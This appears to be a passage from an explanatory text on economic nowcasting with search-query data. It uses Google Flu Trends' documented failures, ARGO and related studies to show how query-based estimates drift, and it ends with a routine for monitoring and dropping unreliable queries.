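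Sampling noise adds to the error, most of all where few people use Google. The analyst can at least check her quarterly estimates against the official annual figure. If she estimates growth of 1%, 1%, 0% and 2% from a year earlier in the four quarters, annual growth should be about 1%. If the official figure is 5%, either the borrowed relation is wrong for her country or the official figure is wrong. In a country with weak statistics, she may need other evidence, such as electricity use or tax receipts, to decide which.

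## How query-based estimates go wrong in use

A model that passes its tests can still fail later because people, search engines and news coverage keep changing. The best-documented failure is Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008. It estimated illness, but it worked like an economic nowcast, which can fail for the same reasons.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends estimated a weekly figure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The CDC needs a week or more to collect and publish it. Google's engineers ranked 50 million common searches by how closely each had followed the CDC's figures between 2003 and 2007, and added the best 45 into a single query share. That share was the only predictor in the regression that produced the estimates. The engineers used past CDC figures to fit the regression, but not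 as inputs to the weekly estimates. On held-back data from 2007–2008, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

David Lazer and his co-authors argued in *The Parable of Google Flu*, published in *Science* in 2014, that Google Flu Trends was likely to pick up chance matches because its engineers fitted 50 million candidate search terms to only 1,152 data points. Flu usually peaks in winter, as do many other things, and the paper describes the first model as "part flu detector, part winter detector". The engineers removed searches about high-school basketball by hand, but a winter search that sounds medical is much harder to spot.

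In spring 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, spread across the United States outside the usual flu season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reports that flu-like illness peaked at 2.7% of doctor visits in that first wave, while the Google Flu Trends estimate peaked at 1.5%. The model captured about 3% of the visits above the seasonal norm.

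The searches in the model explain much of the error. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, found that searches for complications such as pneumonia made up 42% of the model's search volume, and that people made fewer of these searches in 2009 than the number of flu cases implied. Searches for "symptoms of flu" kept following the official figures. The model's correlation with those figures was 0.29 from March to August but 0.91 for the whole pandemic period, because the much larger autumn wave dominated the calculation. A high correlation over a long period can therefore hide poor estimates in the months that matter most.

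Google replaced the model in September 2009 with one that used about 160 searches, only 11 of them from the old list. The new model explained 94% of the variation in the data used to fit it. Olson and colleagues found that it explained 73% of the variation from its introduction until March 2013. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. The largest error came in the week of 13 January 2013, when the model estimated 10.56% and the CDC's figure was 4.52%. Before that season, its largest error had been 1.13 percentage points.

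### Why the estimates stayed too high

*Google Disease Trends*, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues at Google, attributes Google Flu Trends' overestimate of the 2012–13 flu season to heavy media coverage, which led worried people to search for flu. The system had a detector that removed sudden spikes, but it was designed for news spikes lasting three to seven days, and this surge lasted the whole season. The engineers had also not updated the model since 2009, because it had performed well.

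*The Parable of Google Flu* argues that news coverage cannot easily explain why the estimates were too high for more than two years, since the 2009 model had handled the panics over bird flu and swine flu. The paper points instead to changes in Google's search page. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it had begun showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors.

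The timing fits, since the long run of high estimates began two months after the first of these changes. But healthy people who had just watched a news report might type the same searches, and only Google has the data to separate the two groups.

Whichever side of this dispute is right, the most important problem for nowcasting is that Flu Trends did not use the CDC's recent figures, which would have exposed its errors every week. The table uses the figures Copeland and colleagues published, in percent of doctor visits. The fourth column applies a simple correction, subtracting the previous week's error from the new estimate.

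| Week beginning | CDC | Flu Trends | Flu Trends, corrected | CDC's figure for the previous week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65 | 8.62 | 6.79 | 6.07 |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33 | 10.11 | 6.14 | 4.65 |
| 13 January | 4.52 | 10.56 | 4.78 | 4.33 |
| 20 January | 4.22 | 9.41 | 3.37 | 4.52 |
| Average miss | | 5.2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The correction removes three-quarters of the error because the misses were similar from week to week. Even so, repeating the CDC's last figure would have been more accurate.

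Re-estimating the model would also have helped. Copeland and colleagues refitted the same model to data from 2003 to 2012, and its average miss over the five weeks from 23 December 2012 fell from 4.6 points to 2.4. An elastic net, which gives each search its own coefficient, reduced it to 1.1. These gains benefited from hindsight, since the engineers already knew what had gone wrong that season.

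### Combining queries with lags

The rule "same as last week" was more accurate than Flu Trends over the service's whole life as well as in its worst month. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared the two from March 2007 to August 2015 in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*. The rule had a mean absolute error of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Flu Trends. With the CDC's first published figures, the only ones a forecaster would have had at the time, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42.

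The searches could still be useful despite this comparison, because they may contain information that the rule doesn't. For 2011–2013, *The Parable of Google Flu* gives a mean absolute error of 0.486 for Flu Trends alone, 0.311 for a model using lagged CDC data and seasonal effects, and 0.232 for a model combining all of these. Adding the searches therefore reduced the error by about a quarter, even in the years when they did worst.

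Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) rebuilt the method around this idea in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. Their model, ARGO, uses the CDC's past figures and 100 searches. They refitted it with LASSO every week to the latest two years of data, and on average it kept only 14 of the searches. The table shows each RMSE as a multiple of the error from repeating last week's figure, so a number above 1 means the model did worse than simply repeating that figure.

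| Model | March 2009–July 2015 | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu Trends | 2.22 | 0.77 | 4.45 |
| Three lags | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| Three lags and the Flu Trends estimate | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.28 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Adding the finished Flu Trends estimate to the lags made estimates for the 2012–13 season slightly worse. ARGO did much better with the same kind of search data, probably because it could reduce the weight of individual searches as they became unreliable. The surge of searches that winter still made ARGO miss the peak, but only by one week, compared with about four for Flu Trends.

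Yang and colleagues designed ARGO after these seasons were over, so the test was retrospective. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) comes closer to what a forecaster would have faced, because it uses the CDC's figures as first published. Kandula and Shaman corrected each Flu Trends estimate using the previous three weeks of official figures and Flu Trends estimates. Outside the 2012–13 season, the correction reduced the mean squared error by 44%, to below that of the CDC's first report. For 2012–13 it removed 89% of the error, but the CDC's first report was still more accurate. Kandula and Shaman add that their later search-based nowcasts made no large errors in the unusually severe seasons of 2017–18 and 2018–19.

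Google also revised Flu Trends, using the elastic net and giving searches less weight when news coverage was heavy. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, found that the revised model was too high in 23 of its first 31 weeks, with a peak about 30% above the CDC's. Each week's error still resembled the previous week's. Over 30 weeks, the revised model's mean absolute error was 0.211, close to the 0.233 of a model with only lags and seasonal effects. A model that combined those lags and seasonal effects with Flu Trends and its past errors reached 0.085. This improvement was statistically significant across the ten regions but not nationally, where the sample was too short.

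### Searches driven by news

News coverage can distort search volumes, including coverage of the nowcast itself. When Google launched Flu Trends in 2008, the New York Times printed one of the searches in the model, and searches for it increased immediately. Google kept its list of search terms secret to prevent this, which also kept outsiders from checking the model.

Cook and colleagues excluded two weeks in late April and early May 2009 from their evaluation because of intense media attention to swine flu. A forecaster cannot skip such weeks, since that is when the public most wants an estimate.

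One sign that news is driving searches is that general terms gain search share relative to specific ones. In the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, names for the disease rose from 3% to 11% of the search volume in Google's updated model, while searches for particular symptoms fell from 39% to 28%. In an economic nowcast, the equivalent would be a jump in searches for "recession" without a similar jump in "how to file for unemployment". But even claim-related searches can respond to an announcement, as they did when US unemployment benefits were extended in July 2010.

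The safest fix is to prefer searches that only an affected person has reason to make, and to include lags so that an error cannot persist. An analyst can also count news articles on the subject and give searches less weight when coverage is heavy, as Google did. Lazer and colleagues warn that this approach could fail when coverage and flu are both high. The objection is stronger for economic data because a recession is a news story, so the correction would give searches less weight just when they are most informative.

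### Changes made by the provider

Google often changes its search page, and its official blog reported 86 changes in June and July 2012. Some of these changes affect what people type. Hölzl and colleagues give the example of automatic completion, which Google introduced in 2008. If the search box suggests "unemployment benefits online" to someone who has typed "unemployment", many people will accept the suggestion, and that phrase will gain searches while others lose them. Analysts can recognize this when one phrase rises sharply and its close alternatives fall, but their total hardly changes. A combined query that covers all the phrases avoids the problem.

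Changes in how Google collects data are harder to see, because Google can apply them to past months. In 2022 it told users of the Google Health Trends API, a restricted service for researchers, that it would draw on a more comprehensive sample of searches. It made the change on 18 July and applied it to all data from 1 January 2022, a date that Google Trends also marks on its public graphs. Myburgh (2022), in *Infodemiologists Beware*, had downloaded weekly data on 421 topics in 30 countries that June for another project, and repeated the download on 22 July.

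| Period | Median correlation between the June and July downloads |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.955 |
| 2020 | 0.961 |
| 2021 | 0.956 |
| January–May 2022 | 0.262 |

The new values for 2022 were mostly higher. The three earlier years show how much sampling noise normally makes two downloads differ, so the drop in 2022 is far too large to come from noise alone.

A forecaster working in June 2022 could not have found this break, because it was not yet in her data. If she had kept her old file and added only the newest value in August, the larger numbers would have produced a false increase in her estimate of activity. An analyst can detect the break by comparing a new download with the saved one over the months they share. The comparison should cover more than the average level, because Google's updates can also change the number of zeros and the amount of noise, according to *Restoring the Forecasting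 Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*. As with the other marked breaks, the repair is to download the whole history again and use a separate level for the later months.

A provider can also withdraw data altogether. Google stopped publishing Flu Trends estimates in August 2015 without giving a reason, and later closed Google Correlate, on which several nowcasting studies had relied. Other data disappear on a schedule. The page of currently trending searches keeps only the past seven days. Urman and colleagues have saved it every day since November 2024, but they lost about 14 days of data to server failures that they did not notice at once. Anyone who depends on such a source needs a program that saves the files, an alarm for missing files, and a model that does not use query data and is ready to run on the day the source closes.

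### Automated searches

Software also makes searches, sometimes to manipulate Google's results. Google has ways of detecting these searches but may deliberately leave them in Google Trends. If it removed them, the people responsible could compare the public index with their own activity and learn which searches Google had recognised. That would make it harder to keep such searches out of other Google products.

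Nobody outside Google knows how many automated searches remain in its data, and there seems to be no well-documented case of them spoiling an economic nowcast. Rare terms are the most exposed. If a phrase gets 500 genuine searches a day, 100 automated ones raise its share by 20%, but they would raise the share of a phrase with 100,000 searches by only 0.1%. Google removes repeated searches by the same person within a short time, so a program would have to search from many addresses to have much effect.

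Automated searches may start and stop abruptly, continue at the same rate through nights and weekends, or repeat one exact wording while its misspellings and synonyms stay flat. An analyst can look for these signs by checking hourly data for the past week and comparing the phrase with its variants. Adding many variants together dilutes the effect of automated searches, and capping how far one term can move the estimate limits the error. People may also manipulate search volumes deliberately. *The Parable of Google Flu* describes attempts by political campaigns and companies to make a candidate or product appear popular on Twitter. People would have a similar motive if a published nowcast moved financial markets.

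### AI assistants and the mix of searches

Someone who has lost a job can now ask a chatbot how to claim benefits and never use a search engine. Google also answers many questions itself, through AI Overviews, which are summaries above the search results, and AI Mode, a conversational service. Both run their own searches to write an answer. Google excludes these searches from Google Trends; otherwise, a single question could add several searches to the count. Google's explanation does not make clear whether Trends counts the question that the person typed into AI Mode.

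*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) provides some evidence on the move to chatbots, using browsing records from a panel of 45,386 households. While OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's search function in stages between October 2024 and February 2025, the share of active desktop households that visited ChatGPT rose from 4.6% to a peak of about 7.9%. The share that made a Google search stayed near 49%.

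These figures measure reach, not the number of searches. A household that cuts its Google searches from 30 a week to 20 still counts as a Google user. The figures also leave out phones and do not show which subjects people took to the chatbot. For a nowcast, the subjects matter more than the total, as the formula for the query share shows. If a fraction *a* of the searches for a term moves elsewhere, and a fraction *b* of all searches does, then

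new share = old share × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − b)

Suppose that all searches fall by 20% and that the number of people losing their jobs stays the same.

| Searches about benefits that move to chatbots | Change in their query share |
|---|---|
| None | +25% |
| 20% | 0 |
| 40% | −25% |

In the first case, people make the same number of benefit searches as before, but a nowcast would show rising unemployment. In the last case, it would show a boom. A gradual change is less dangerous because frequent re-estimation can largely absorb it. A 25% rise spread over two years, for example, is about 1% a month. But if Google changed how it answers every benefit question on a single day, the resulting drop in searches could look like a sudden improvement in the labour market.

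The analyst can correct for the overall loss of searches in the same way as for growth in total searches. The loss specific to one term does not show up in other terms, so the analyst can detect it only when the official figures arrive and the errors begin to fall mostly in one direction.

People who get used to chatbots may also type longer questions into search engines. A Google Trends request for "unemployment benefits" would still count longer searches that contain both words, but it would miss "can I get money after being laid off". This and the percentages in the table are inferences from how the tool works. There seems to be no published test yet of how AI assistants have affected economic nowcasts.

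### Sudden shocks

A sudden shock can change the number of searches that each event produces, as it did for benefit claims in March 2020. The first sign is an estimation error far larger than any in the test period. The second is a coefficient that changes sharply each time the analyst refits the model.

Yang and colleagues report that ARGO's estimate was too low at the start of the swine flu outbreak, in the week ending 2 May 2009, because past figures pulled it towards the normal level for the season. By the following week, ARGO had shifted some weight from past figures to searches, and its estimate improved.

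One new week among 104 can change the coefficients sharply because regression minimises squared errors. A week with a miss ten times the usual size counts as much as 100 ordinary weeks. This lets the model adapt quickly, but a few extreme weeks can then determine the coefficients for the next two years. Once a shock has passed, the analyst should also fit the model without those weeks, or with a limit on their influence, and publish the version with the smaller errors on new figures.

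### Users who differ from the population

Search data cover only people who search on the engine that supplies the data. Myburgh lists Google's market share in June 2022 as 87% in the United States, 76% in Japan, 70% in South Korea and under 4% in China. Hölzl and colleagues add that age and economic status affect how often people use Google, and that its mix of users keeps changing.

A constant difference between people who search and the wider population does little harm, because the regression adjusts to it. Estimates go wrong when the people affected change. Suppose that 80% of young office workers search for benefits after losing a job, compared with 40% of older factory workers. Factory closures would then produce half as many searches as office layoffs that cut the same number of jobs, and a model fitted to office layoffs would estimate about half the actual rise in claims.

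Google Flu Trends was also less accurate in some places than in others. In New York City, 14.3% of emergency visits were for flu-like illness at the peak of the first wave in 2009. For comparison, Olson and colleagues had to use the original model's estimate for the whole state, which peaked at 1.4%. Kandula and Shaman also found larger errors in states with fewer people, where search data are sparser.

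An analyst can compare the nowcast's errors with official figures by age, region or industry to see whether the errors are concentrated in one group. If they are, a separate model for each region may help, provided that each region has enough searches. If official figures for a group arrive early, the analyst can add them directly to the model.

### A routine for running a nowcast

Most of these failures show up in the data before they do much harm, but the analyst has to check for them on a fixed schedule and decide beforehand how she will respond.

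1. *Write the rules down first.* Record the target, the day of each estimate, the baseline model, the length of the fitting window and the conditions for dropping the queries.
2. *Save every download.* Keep each raw file unchanged, with its date, search terms, place and window, and set an alarm for missing files. The label matters as much as the file. Lazer and colleagues found that a file on Google's site labelled as the 2009 flu model actually held the results of the 2008 one, and they could confirm this only from an old copy of the site in the Internet Archive.
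3. *Check the searches before using them.* Compare the new file with the previous one over the months they share, including the number of zeros. Then look at a few terms unrelated to the economy. If they all moved together, the cause is probably the denominator or the provider.
4. *Save the estimate before the official figure appears.* Store the estimates of the query model and the baseline side by side, so that nobody can improve them afterwards.
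5. *Record both errors at each release.* Note the sign as well as the size, and add the revised official figure later. In addition to the average error, keep a count of how many misses in a row have been in the same direction.
6. *Re-estimate on schedule.* Refit the coefficients at every release and reconsider the list of queries once a year. Unscheduled changes are sometimes necessary, but the analyst should then run the old version alongside the new one for several releases.

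The conditions for dropping the queries should cover both bias and accuracy. For bias, a simple trigger is eight weekly estimates in a row that miss in the same direction, or six monthly ones. If misses were independent and equally likely to be high or low, each run would happen by chance about once in five years.

This trigger would have caught the errors in Flu Trends, whose estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Wherever the other eight weeks fell, there would have been eight high estimates in a row by the week of 30 December 2012, two weeks before the worst miss.

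The accuracy condition should be looser. Queries help mostly when a downturn begins, so an analyst who drops them as soon as their error exceeds the baseline's may lose them just before she needs them. She could drop them only when their average error over the latest 12 months, or 26 weeks for a weekly statistic, is more than 10% above the baseline's. The exact limit matters less than choosing it before the errors are known.

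When either condition is met, she publishes the baseline estimate and says so. She keeps the query model running in the background while she looks for the cause, and publishes its estimates again only after it has matched or beaten the baseline for a period she also fixed in advance, such as six releases.
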